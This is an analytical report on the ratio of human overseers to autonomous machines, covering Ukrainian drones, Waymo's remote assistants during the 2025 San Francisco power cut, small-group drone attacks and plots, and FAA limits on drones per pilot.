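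Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned in September 2026 about losing control over military AI, according to 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* ("Autonomy without control", 2026). His warning is harder to dismiss because he would gain a lot from drones that need no pilots.

One argument against individual approval is that Ukraine has too few soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that frontline units are often at 50 to 60% of their intended strength, and some are at only 30%. Analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000. In some sectors, at most twelve fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. When there is nobody to spare, a rule that ties up a pilot for each drone may lead to the deaths of other soldiers. Supporters of area approval can also point out that nobody approves where each rocket in an artillery barrage lands. A drone that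 looks for a tank might do less harm to civilians than a barrage across the same field.

That comparison is fair if the drones replace artillery, but less convincing if cheap swarms lead to attacks that nobody would otherwise have made. The shortage of people is also a better argument for automating the journey than for automating the decision to strike. On the 55-minute bombing flight, software that flies there and back saves the pilot 50 minutes. Removing the pilot from the strike would save only five more, though it would also remove the limit of eleven drones per pilot.

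On short flights, deciding whether to strike takes up a larger share of the pilot's time, so the case for automating that decision is stronger. Jamming adds to the case because a drone can lose its link while it waits for approval. To deal with this, the soldiers in the AI Incident Database account chose the target while they still had a connection and left only the last approach to the software. A person still decided on every strike, but the process took two people.

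## Waymo: 70 remote assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs people less often than Ukraine's bomber drones, which pilots take over for the last few minutes before each strike. Waymo's cars drive themselves for the whole trip and send a question to a person only when something is unclear. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty to answer questions from roughly 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43. This works well as long as the questions arrive at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, too many arrived together, and some cars stood still at dark traffic lights until someone answered.

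### From the car's request to the answer

Remote assistance means responding to requests from a self-driving vehicle that continues to drive itself. The staff, whom Waymo calls agents, don't steer or brake. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the advice that Aurora's staff give its driverless trucks to a dispatcher's advice to a human driver. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because Waymo's agents don't follow any particular car the way a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish.

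Waymo's letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies about this work, describes the process:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently go on.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent in a shared pool who is certified for that type of question.
3. The car stays in control and keeps looking for its own answer. Waymo says the vast majority of requests end here, before an agent replies.
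4. Otherwise the agent looks at the scene and responds. Some requests only need a check on whether the car is empty or clean, while others need a suggested path around an obstacle.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and takes the next request, which can come from any car in the fleet.

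Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to look at the scene. A separate group of senior agents deals with collisions, police and towing.

How much a slow answer matters depends on what the car does in the meantime. If it can keep driving, a delay hardly matters. Aurora says its trucks will pull off the road safely if nobody responds. But in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says cars unsure about a dark traffic light wait until an agent has dealt with the request.

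### What one to 43 leaves out

The ratio of 3,000 cars to 70 agents includes cars that are charging or being cleaned. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or about 23 per agent.

Nobody watches those 23 cars either. An agent may help a car in Austin and then one in San Francisco, and at any moment most cars aren't waiting for help. The 70 include the senior agents who handle collisions, so fewer than 70 may be free for ordinary questions. But the figure leaves out the mechanics, cleaners, electricians and roadside staff who keep the cars running. Waymo describes its agents as a relatively small part of the staff supporting the fleet.

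The fleet has grown since February. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The February count of agents appears to be the latest that Waymo has published, so the current ratio is unknown. If 70 agents were still on duty, there would be one for about every 57 cars now and one for about every 286 in a fleet of 20,000.

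Waymo says that better software has materially reduced requests per mile, and that its staffing will follow demand. For 70 agents to serve 20,000 cars with the same workload as in February, requests per car would have to fall by 85%. A drop that large is conceivable. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles has since cut the share to about 6%. Software can evidently remove most requests of one kind, but the falling share doesn't show whether the total fell, because other kinds may have become more common.

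### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, states that none of them disclosed how often their staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that a raw count of requests would be misleading, since its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point, but Waymo could address it by publishing only the requests for which a car had to wait. Without knowing how often staff step in, outsiders cannot work out how many cars one agent can support.

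The companies were more open about transmission delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility's delay averaged 100 to 140 milliseconds but reached 500 in the worst case. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave no averages.

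Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. Transmission probably adds less delay than the agent's response time. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 11 feet during a 250-millisecond transmission delay, but 220 feet in the five seconds an agent might take to look at the scene and reply. The car therefore has to check any advice against its current surroundings, even when the connection is fast.

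All seven companies said their vehicles would do this and ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office cites a counterexample from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

The case suggests a limit to what the car's own check can catch. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist, because its sensors detect the cyclist. It has more trouble rejecting a wrong answer about what a situation means, because it was already unsure when it asked. The incident shows that an agent's mistake can get past the check, though one case can't establish how often this happens. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have in the same areas.

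About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence and are trained in American road rules. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. Markey's office has asked whether the agent in the school-bus case had an American licence, but doesn't have an answer.

Tesla gives its staff the most direct control. As a last resort, they may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Each car driven this way needs its own operator, so the method would help little if hundreds of cars got stuck at once. Waymo has a tool that lets a senior agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training. Aurora's trucks accept no remote steering or braking, which limits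 what a hacker could do.

### How 70 agents could fall behind

The companies keep the real frequency secret, so this example uses invented numbers. If all 3,000 cars are on the road and each needs one 30-second answer from an agent every hour, the fleet would create 90,000 seconds of work an hour. Each agent has 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the work would occupy 25 agents, a fan-out of 120 cars per agent.

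| Answers needed per car per hour | Agents needed | Cars per agent at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 120 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 2.8 | 70 | 43 |
| 5 | 125 | 24 |

At 2.8 answers per car per hour, all 70 agents would be busy all the time. They would start to fall behind slightly below that rate because requests arrive unevenly, but sharing requests across a large pool keeps delays small. At 2.4 answers per car per hour, an average of 60 agents would be busy. The standard formula for telephone call centres predicts that only about one request in seven would then have to wait, for about three seconds on average. Managers who looked only at waiting times would see little wrong until nearly all the agents were busy.

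Waits get much longer beyond the limit. If each car needs five answers per hour of driving, it drives for an average of 12 minutes between questions. Seventy agents can answer 140 questions a minute, so they need more than 21 minutes to give each of the 3,000 cars one answer. If cars stop while they wait, each will stand still for about nine minutes for every 12 it drives, and about 1,250 cars will be waiting at any moment. The robots in Crandall and Cummings's eight-robot teams lost half their time in much the same way.

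Simultaneous requests can overwhelm the agents even when the hourly average is low. If 829 cars in San Francisco each sent one 30-second question at the same time, 70 free agents would need about six minutes to answer them all. If 25 of those agents were busy with ordinary requests from other cities, the remaining 45 would need more than nine minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. According to Waymo's filing, they had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and remote assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended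 its ride service at about 5.55 p.m.

The fleet recorded 1,593 stops in the area during those eleven hours. California counts a stop when a car stands still for at least two minutes and can't continue without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), from the county's transport authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars. There were only 829 cars, and some stopped more than once. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of all stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

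The effects were still serious. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. Crews had to retrieve about 60 cars in person, and police or firefighters moved at least two of them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to "a concentrated spike" in requests, as the example of correlated demand would predict. However, the total number of requests was probably not large. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if each of 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the 58 hours of work, spread over eleven hours, would have kept only five or six agents busy.

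Those requests would have overwhelmed 70 agents only if nearly all had arrived within about an hour. They would then have occupied 58 agents, for a total of 83 with the 25 busy on other requests in the example. But many of the crossings must have happened earlier in the afternoon, when Waymo reports no notable trouble, and the cars asked for confirmation at only some of them, so something besides the number of cars was probably involved.

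Several explanations are plausible. Answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, because a dark intersection full of stuck traffic is hard to judge from camera images. Perhaps only some agents were certified to answer that question. Waymo may have had fewer than 70 people on duty in December, since that figure dates from February.

The queue itself may have been badly managed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suggests that they can create "spiraling delays" worse than a shortage of staff would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers a blocked car before the one blocking it achieves nothing, and the blocked cars may send requests of their own. Smith labels this explanation as speculation, but Fortune (2025) quotes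 Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who similarly saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many requests arrived each minute and how many qualified agents were available.

Waymo's changes since then mostly reduce the number of requests cars send to remote assistants. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context for crossing dark intersections without help. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. These changes seem more useful than hiring alone, because a single update can eliminate the same request from every car. But they are designed for power cuts, and the next problem that affects many cars at once may be different.

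At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company could increase the number of agents as demand rose. Another manager couldn't say how many extra people the company had hired for surges. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, though two weeks earlier the company had published the two numbers needed to estimate it roughly. Waymo withheld the more useful information about how many agents it could add and how quickly.

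In another mass stoppage, on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. It isn't clear that a backlog of questions caused this, so it is weaker evidence about staffing than the power cut. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to more cities. If many cars meet the same new situation at once, the remote assistants will again get many questions at the same time.

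Much of the demand for remote assistance in December came from a cautious rule. When the service was new, Waymo had programmed its cars to ask for confirmation of what they saw at dark traffic signals, and it hadn't adjusted that rule for a fleet of thousands. Someone using robots to cause harm could leave out such requests. The robots would then crash or go astray more often, but they wouldn't have to wait for a person to answer.

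### Rules with and without a fixed ratio

China reportedly requires at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis. Under that rule, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 operators on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo has. Aviation regulators also limit how many aircraft one person may fly at once.

A ratio of one operator to three cars would have helped in San Francisco. If all 829 cars had asked a 30-second question at once, each would have had an answer within 90 seconds. The ratio is also easy to inspect, since an official only has to count people and cars.

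A fixed ratio is expensive on ordinary days. With one question per car per hour, 25 of the 1,000 operators would be busy at any moment and the other 975 would be idle. With so little to do, operators may stop paying attention. A fixed ratio also requires as many operators for cars that send one question a week as for cars that send ten an hour, so a company can't reduce its staff by improving its software. And it can fail to protect anyone if the operators lack the right training or the cars lose their connection to them.

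California instead regulates one part of the response time. A state law, AB 1777, required robotaxi companies to provide a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which emergency services can reach a human within 30 seconds. During the power cut, the dispatcher waited about a hundred times as long. Companies can decide how many people they need to meet the limit. But the law's limit applies to calls from firefighters and police, not requests from cars, so a company could staff the phone line well and still leave hundreds of cars waiting for remote assistance.

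The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Missy Cummings of George Mason University says the San Francisco power cut shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

A regulator could set a time limit for answering questions from the cars themselves and test compliance with a simulated surge. For example, a company might have to show that it can answer 829 simultaneous questions within two minutes. If each question takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 280 in that time. The company would need either 208 agents or about a third as many questions from its cars. A monthly average response time would be a much weaker test, because one terrible hour would barely affect it.

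Companies can also respond to a surge by running fewer cars. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if they have too much to do, will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more people or move work to another centre. The ratio of cars to staff can therefore change with the workload. Running fewer cars only works if the company acts early, since a car already stuck at an intersection still needs an answer from remote staff or a tow truck. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and Waymo's decision to suspend rides.

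## Attacks with several drones by small groups

A small group planning an attack has to find people it trusts, so a shortage of operators could hold it back much more than it would Waymo, which can hire more remote assistants when its cars need them. However, documented attacks or plots that clearly failed for that reason are hard to find. Air defences, arrests and a lack of drones explain more of the failures. As early as 2018, attackers apparently sent thirteen drones at fixed targets without steering each one.

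### The argument that operators are scarce

*A Plague of Locusts* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2023) makes the most detailed academic case for taking such attacks seriously. It examines which terrorist groups might use several drones together, whether launched all at once or coordinated with one another. The first half reviews research on terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, air power, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. The second half is a threat assessment, which estimates the danger based on what groups want and can do rather than on a count of past attacks.

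Kallenborn and colleagues judge jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants the most likely to attempt such attacks, because the Islamic State, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis had all used individual drones. These groups could develop the technology themselves, get it from a friendly state, steal it or obtain it by hacking. Using several drones brings more publicity and potentially many more casualties, at less risk to the attackers. But it requires considerable skill, takes a long time to master and may fail.

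*Swarming Terror* (2022), a shorter article by the same researchers, notes that a terrorist can order 50 drones online, but "having 50 drones does not mean having 50 hands to fly them". Most terrorist cells have only a handful of attackers. The article cites a 2008 estimate by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that pilots perform much worse when controlling more than about four drones at once. At four each, 50 drones would still need 13 pilots. Large groups might train that many, but the researchers think a small cell or a person acting alone would find it all but impossible.

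The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* says that past attacks generally used a single drone because terrorist networks keep their members apart to avoid detection, which makes it difficult for several pilots to work together. It argues that autonomy removes this limitation.

These arguments about what should hold attackers back are plausible, but a threat assessment can't show how often a group had drones ready and nobody to fly them. The figure of four drones also applies to a pilot who has to look after each one in flight. *Swarming Terror* discusses training more pilots and buying or developing software that coordinates the drones, but it says little about the much simpler option of giving each drone its own fixed route, which needs neither.

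The article also includes one of the sceptics' arguments, that affordable drones can't carry much, so terrorists may prefer an older weapon such as a truck bomb. After Ukraine's 2025 airfield strike, Kallenborn returned to the subject in HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms*, written with John Sullivan, a retired police officer. They describe drone use by criminals and terrorists as still experimental, and expect true swarms to make an attack more expensive and difficult. The second point could become less true if autonomy gets cheaper, but they are right that a group has to pay for the technology before it can save on pilots.

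### How many drones attackers have used

In *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (2024), Håvard Haugstvedt of the University of Stavanger in Norway used news reports, existing databases and social media to count 1,122 attacks that non-state groups carried out with armed drones between 2006 and 2023.

| Drones in the attack | Number of attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 886 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 161 | 14.3% |
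| 3 | 26 | 2.3% |
| 4 or more | About 49 | 4.4% |

The first and last rows are calculated from the percentages. They probably overstate the share of single-drone attacks, because Haugstvedt assumed one drone unless a report said otherwise. If a report mentioned "drones" without a number, he recorded two.

Most of these attackers were not small secret cells, which weakens the apparent fit with The Strategist's explanation. The Islamic State and groups with ties to Iran, such as the Houthis and Hezbollah, carried out about 77% of the attacks. Even if all other attackers always used one drone, at least 73% of the attacks by these larger groups must also have used only one.

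The Islamic State made 257 of the attacks, many while defending Mosul and Raqqa, and the Houthis made 431. Both must have had drone operators. An American general quoted in *Swarming Terror* said that the Islamic State once had twelve drones overhead in Mosul. So even groups that could fly several drones at once seem to have usually sent only one. One may have been enough, or they may have wanted to save the rest.

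We can't tell which from the data, because Haugstvedt doesn't report how many people took part in each attack, how many drones a group had left, or whether anyone steered them. Defences do seem to have mattered more over time. Defenders intercepted the drones in 21% of the attacks in the 2020 version of the study and 37.3% of those in the full dataset. The newer attacks include many against Israel and ships in the Red Sea, so better-defended targets may explain some of the rise.

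### Thirteen drones in Syria

On the night of 5 January 2018, ten drones approached Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria and three approached its naval base at Tartus. TWZ's *Russia Says January 5th Attack On Its Syrian Air Base* (2018) reproduces the Russian defence ministry's account, in which electronic-warfare units took control of six drones and air defences shot down the other seven. The ministry reported no casualties or damage. AFP's *Drone attack on Russian bases in Syria; no casualties* (2018) gives the same numbers, citing the same ministry.

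Russia has given two accounts of how the drones flew. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* describes a briefing on 11 January at which a Russian general showed maps of pre-programmed routes that the defence ministry said it had downloaded from captured drones. In October, according to DW's *Russia says US helped drones target Russians* (2018), a Russian deputy defence minister said the drones had switched to manual control when they reached Russian jamming. He accused the crew of an American reconnaissance plane of helping to coordinate them. The Pentagon had denied an earlier suggestion of American help.

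The first account is somewhat more credible because the ministry showed maps, though it gave no way to check them. The second came nine months later and was mainly an accusation against the United States. The general had also claimed that militants couldn't have developed the drones without outside help. DFRLab doubts this because the parts were on sale online and the Daily Beast had found homemade drones on a rebel arms market in Syria.

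None of these accounts gives the number of people involved, and the Russian ministry hadn't identified the attackers. If the routes were preset, the number of pilots hardly mattered, and the flights might have looked the same whether one person launched all thirteen drones in turn or each drone had its own launch team. The attack was probably a salvo in Militarnyi's terms, because there is no evidence that the drones coordinated in flight, although TWZ took it as a sign that the age of drone swarms had arrived.

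Russian defences stopped all thirteen drones. Letting one operator direct more drones would not have changed the outcome unless the attackers had many more to launch.

### With and without a state's help

The two largest attacks in Haugstvedt's data came from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. They launched 17 drones at a Saudi military base in June 2021 and 14 at commercial ships in December 2023. Defenders reportedly intercepted all of them. HSToday reports that the Houthis launched at least 18 drones and three missiles at American ships on 10 January 2024. Haugstvedt cites an Al Jazeera report that American and British forces shot down 21 drones and missiles, which matches that total.

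The number of operators in these attacks and the details of how they controlled the drones aren't public. The Houthis had plenty of practice by then, but their largest recorded attack had grown only from 17 drones to 18 in two and a half years. Interception was a bigger problem for them than any obvious shortage of pilots.

The Houthis could attempt attacks of this size partly because Iran helped them. *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* (Seldon) summarises a study which found that state-sponsored groups, especially those backed by Iran, were the most advanced and had access to military-grade drones. Terrorist groups without a state sponsor were more like Mexican cartels, which modify drones that anyone can buy.

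A group's own ability can be hard to distinguish from its sponsor's. The Houthis claimed the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities that halted over half of the country's daily output, but Kallenborn and colleagues note later evidence that Iran was behind it. The attack therefore does not prove what a small group can do with more autonomy.

A recent case in Colombia shows less sign of state support. In November 2026, drones attacked a police headquarters in the city of Cúcuta. Alsema (2026), in *Illegal armed group carries out first urban drone attack*, reports that the attack injured three members of one family and damaged more than 60 nearby homes. Police jamming reportedly made some drones miss the compound and hit the homes, while the drones that got inside did only minor damage. Alsema points to the ELN, a guerrilla group that has made many drone attacks in a neighbouring region.

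The number of drones and people involved is unknown, as is whether pilots steered the drones, so it's impossible to say whether the attackers were short of operators. The officials' account suggests that jamming determined where much of the damage fell.

Such attacks are becoming more common. *Drone attacks by Colombian armed groups more than double in early 2026* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports the rise in Colombia, and *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes governments across the region struggling to respond. *Mexican village that warned of cartel offensive during World Cup* (ABC News, 2026) reports cartel drone attacks on the rural community of Guajes de Ayala, Mexico.

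Public reports rarely give the number of drones or people in each attack, so they can't show whether the number of drones per operator has changed. An increase in attacks doesn't show this either, because a cartel could have trained more pilots.

### A plot with one drone

The best evidence on people comes from an alleged plot to use drones and snipers to attack a UFC martial-arts event at the White House on 14 June 2026. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies* (2026) names eight defendants. Two pleaded not guilty in July, and a judge set their trial for 14 September, according to AP's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026). The details below are prosecutors' allegations, and all eight men are presumed innocent.

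One member proposed five teams of three, each with one drone operator, according to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*. DroneXL refers to "fifteen operators", but that counts everyone on the teams, including the ten who would not operate drones. Members discussed raising $1,300 for drones and explosives. The alleged leader said he had one drone and was working on more.

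The group may also have been short of operators. The Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* says that one defendant had experience building and flying drones, and that another received $100 for petrol to collect the "drone operator" for the attack. This suggests that the group had found one operator rather than five.

The group had only one drone, so one operator was enough, and the ability to direct five would not have helped. Fox News' *FBI foils alleged drone terror plot targeting White House UFC event* reports that, according to officials, the plotters concluded they lacked some of the technical expertise they needed. DroneXL, which read the first charging documents, calls the drones the least developed part of the plan and notes that the group's guns were real.

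The plot also tests the accomplice argument. If one person could direct the drones of all five teams, the plan would need 11 people instead of 15. With the invented 2% chance that each person refuses or informs, the chance that nobody does would rise from about 74% to 80%. The gain is modest because most of the people in the plan had nothing to do with the drones.

The warning came from outside the group, when the parents of a 19-year-old defendant told police about his weapons purchases and online activity. He had allegedly stockpiled guns, so a plan that needed four fewer drone operators would probably still have included him. None of the published charges describes a member who pulled out on moral grounds. Prosecutors say one man remained willing to take part after the 19-year-old's arrest and arranged another lift.

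The parents' tip suggests that the 2% calculation leaves out some of the risk to a plotter, because each participant has parents, friends or colleagues who may notice something. A plot that needs four fewer people also has fewer relatives and acquaintances who might notice it.

### Where fewer operators would have mattered

The table also includes an alleged Islamic State plot in Kuwait, reported in *Kuwait foils 'ISIS plot' targeting vital infrastructure and arrests suspect* (Mostafa, 2026). The authorities accused one man of building one drone, so the alleged plot was not short of operators.

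| Case | Drones | People | How they flew | Main obstacle | Would needing fewer operators have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmeimim and Tartus, 2018 | 13 | Unknown | Reportedly on preset routes | Air defences | Very little |
| Largest Houthi attacks, 2021–2024 | 14 to 18 | Unknown | Not public | Air defences | Probably not |
| Cúcuta, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Jamming | Impossible to tell |
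| White House plot, 2026 (alleged) | 1 in hand | 8 charged, 15 planned | Planned with five operators | Supply, skill and a tip to police | Only with more drones |
| Kuwait, 2026 (alleged) | 1 | 1 suspect | No flight | Arrest | No |

Under the scale argument, we would expect some groups to have several working drones but too few people to operate them. None of these cases clearly fits that pattern. The White House plot comes closest. If the leader had finished five drones while the group still had only one operator, a system that let that person direct all five would have removed an obstacle.

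A lone attacker has the most to gain from being able to direct more drones at once, because a cell can instead recruit another pilot, though at some risk. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, reports that lone attackers and small cells are increasingly trying to use commercial drones, which are easy to buy but can't carry much. If a lone attacker wants to use several drones and preset routes aren't enough, the main limit may be how many drones one person can direct.

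The limit may also shift as drones get cheaper and more capable. *Moving Targets*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, notes that the hardware and software behind Ukraine's airfield strike are commercially available to anyone. It contrasts that strike with the Islamic State's early drones, which caused alarm and delays but little serious damage. Access to the parts is far from enough to repeat a state security service's operation. But a group that can easily get twenty usable drones will have more trouble finding people to direct them than a group with one.

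The record so far therefore supports the sceptics, mostly because these attackers ran into another obstacle first. It is weaker evidence about a group that already has enough drones and faces weak defences.

### Failed and secret plots

The cases that become public are an unrepresentative sample. Haugstvedt's data includes only attacks that took place, so it leaves out anyone who gave up because they wanted five pilots and found none, or because they couldn't afford the drones. Either obstacle could be common without showing up in the data.

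Public records can miss attacks. Haugstvedt could verify 22 attacks in Mexico, while Mexican officials reported substantially more without giving details such as dates and targets. Governments also choose what to publicise. Russia presented the Khmeimim attack, which it had repelled, as a success. Five days earlier, another attack on the same base had killed two soldiers and damaged aircraft, according to TWZ. Most reports at the time described the earlier attack as a mortar attack, but DFRLab notes that the Wall Street Journal later reported that the attackers had used drones.

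Court cases have a different bias because they cover only plots that police discovered. They probably include too many in which a relative, an informant or a careless message gave the group away, which makes large groups look easier to catch than they may be. Prosecutors also concentrate on proving intent and have little reason to establish how many drones one person could have directed. The charges in the White House case mention one drone the group already had and one defendant with flying experience, but they don't establish how many of the other seven could have flown a drone.

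## Licensing: the American limits on aircraft per person

Licensing determines how many drones a person can lawfully fly at once. This matters for misuse, even though people planning an attack are unlikely to apply for a pilot's licence, because police can step in when someone exceeds the limit without having to prove what that person intended. In the United States, the limit for small drones is one per person unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees to more. For long-distance flights, the FAA has proposed replacing that number with a judgement about each company.

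### One pilot, one drone

eCFR's *Part 107* (2016) contains the federal rules for civil drones weighing less than 55 pounds. Section 107.35 bars anyone from handling the controls of more than one drone at the same time. It also bars anyone from serving as the remote pilot in command, the licensed person responsible for a flight, for more than one. The same limit covers visual observers, who help the pilot watch the drone and the sky around it. Ten drones in the air therefore need ten pilots, plus ten observers if the pilots use them.

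Automation does not allow a person to operate more than one small drone at a time, according to FAA guidance quoted by the law firm Rupprecht Law. A pilot who sends two drones along preset routes at once and never touches the controls breaks the rule as clearly as one who holds two controllers. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) reworded the section that sets this limit and allowed routine flights at night and over people under certain conditions, but it kept the limit at one.

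A second rule limits how many drones one person can direct by requiring that either the pilot or an observer be able to see each drone throughout its flight. A delivery company that wants one person to direct twenty drones across a city needs permission to break both rules.

The licence is fairly easy to get. An applicant must be at least 16, know English, have no condition that would make flying unsafe, and pass a knowledge test. Part 107 doesn't cover air carriers or aircraft that fall under the separate law for recreational flying. The exclusion of air carriers is one reason some delivery companies work under exemptions from airline rules.

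### What waivers allow

To get a waiver, an applicant has to convince the FAA that a flight can be safe without following the usual rule. In 2016 Disney flew a show of 300 Intel drones in Florida with one pilot, and light shows have since become much larger. Alphabet's delivery company, Wing, reportedly has approval for one pilot to oversee up to 32 drones.

A light show follows a preset plan, but Wing's drones leave at different times for different addresses, so their pilot has to be ready for 32 separate problems. Wing's ratio, though lower, is probably a better measure of how much autonomy has reduced the need for attention.

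Waivers have also become common enough to be a burden. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, counted more than 657 active waivers for flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS), up 88% in a year. These waivers concern distance, so the count doesn't show how many pilots may fly several drones, but it explains why companies want a standing rule instead of individual permissions.

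### How one setup error reaches a whole show

On 21 December 2024, several drones fell during a holiday light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The National Transportation Safety Board said in a preliminary report that the show's layout was misaligned with the site and that the drones were missing a file of launch settings. Together, these preparation errors put the flight area in the wrong position relative to the audience.

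A small error in alignment can move distant drones a long way. If someone rotates a drone show by five degrees around its launch point, a drone 40 metres from that point ends up about 3.5 metres out of place, and one 200 metres away is off by about 17 metres. If every drone has the same error, they keep their correct distances from one another. The picture still looks right, so the pilot may not notice that its edge is now above the crowd. If only some drones have the error, they can fly into the others.

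A pilot steering one drone by hand could be just as careless, but would misplace only that drone. A waiver for hundreds of drones therefore has to depend on checks before take-off and a wide gap between the drones and the audience. A software boundary adds little protection if it is based on the same faulty settings. Counting how many drones a pilot can watch would not have caught the alignment error either, because the pilot's workload during the countdown could have been normal.

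### From a licensed pilot to a licensed company

The FAA published its proposal for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025, but it is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. Congress set a deadline of 7 December for the final rule, but the FAA missed the earlier deadline for the proposal by almost a year. The final rule may also differ from the proposal.

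Under the draft, a company would apply for one of two kinds of approval, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. A permit would cover lower-risk work with a limited fleet, such as delivery, farming or surveying, and the FAA could issue it promptly. A certificate would cover larger or faster aircraft and larger fleets. It would require a thorough review, a training programme and a formal system for managing safety.

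The fact sheet lists two required jobs for companies with certificates. The operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including whether staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. Neither needs a pilot certificate. *Part 108 Explained*, by the drone pilot training company Pilot Institute, compares the coordinator's role to a traditional pilot in command's, but notes that the supervisor has final authority over all the company's aircraft.

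| | Part 107, in force | Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | The pilot | The company |
| Drones per person | One, without a waiver | No fixed number; the FAA judges each case |
| Seeing the drone | The pilot or an observer must be able to | Not required |
| Pilot certificate | Required | Not required |
| Final responsibility | Pilot in command | Operations supervisor |

The FAA proposes to drop the pilot certificate because drones are becoming more autonomous. Its proposal, quoted in DroneXL (2025), argues that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as the industry relies more on technology to keep flights safe. A test of steering skill is of little use to the FAA if a coordinator can't steer the drone. The coordinator's judgement still matters, but according to Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*, companies would define the training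 internally, without a universal FAA certification.

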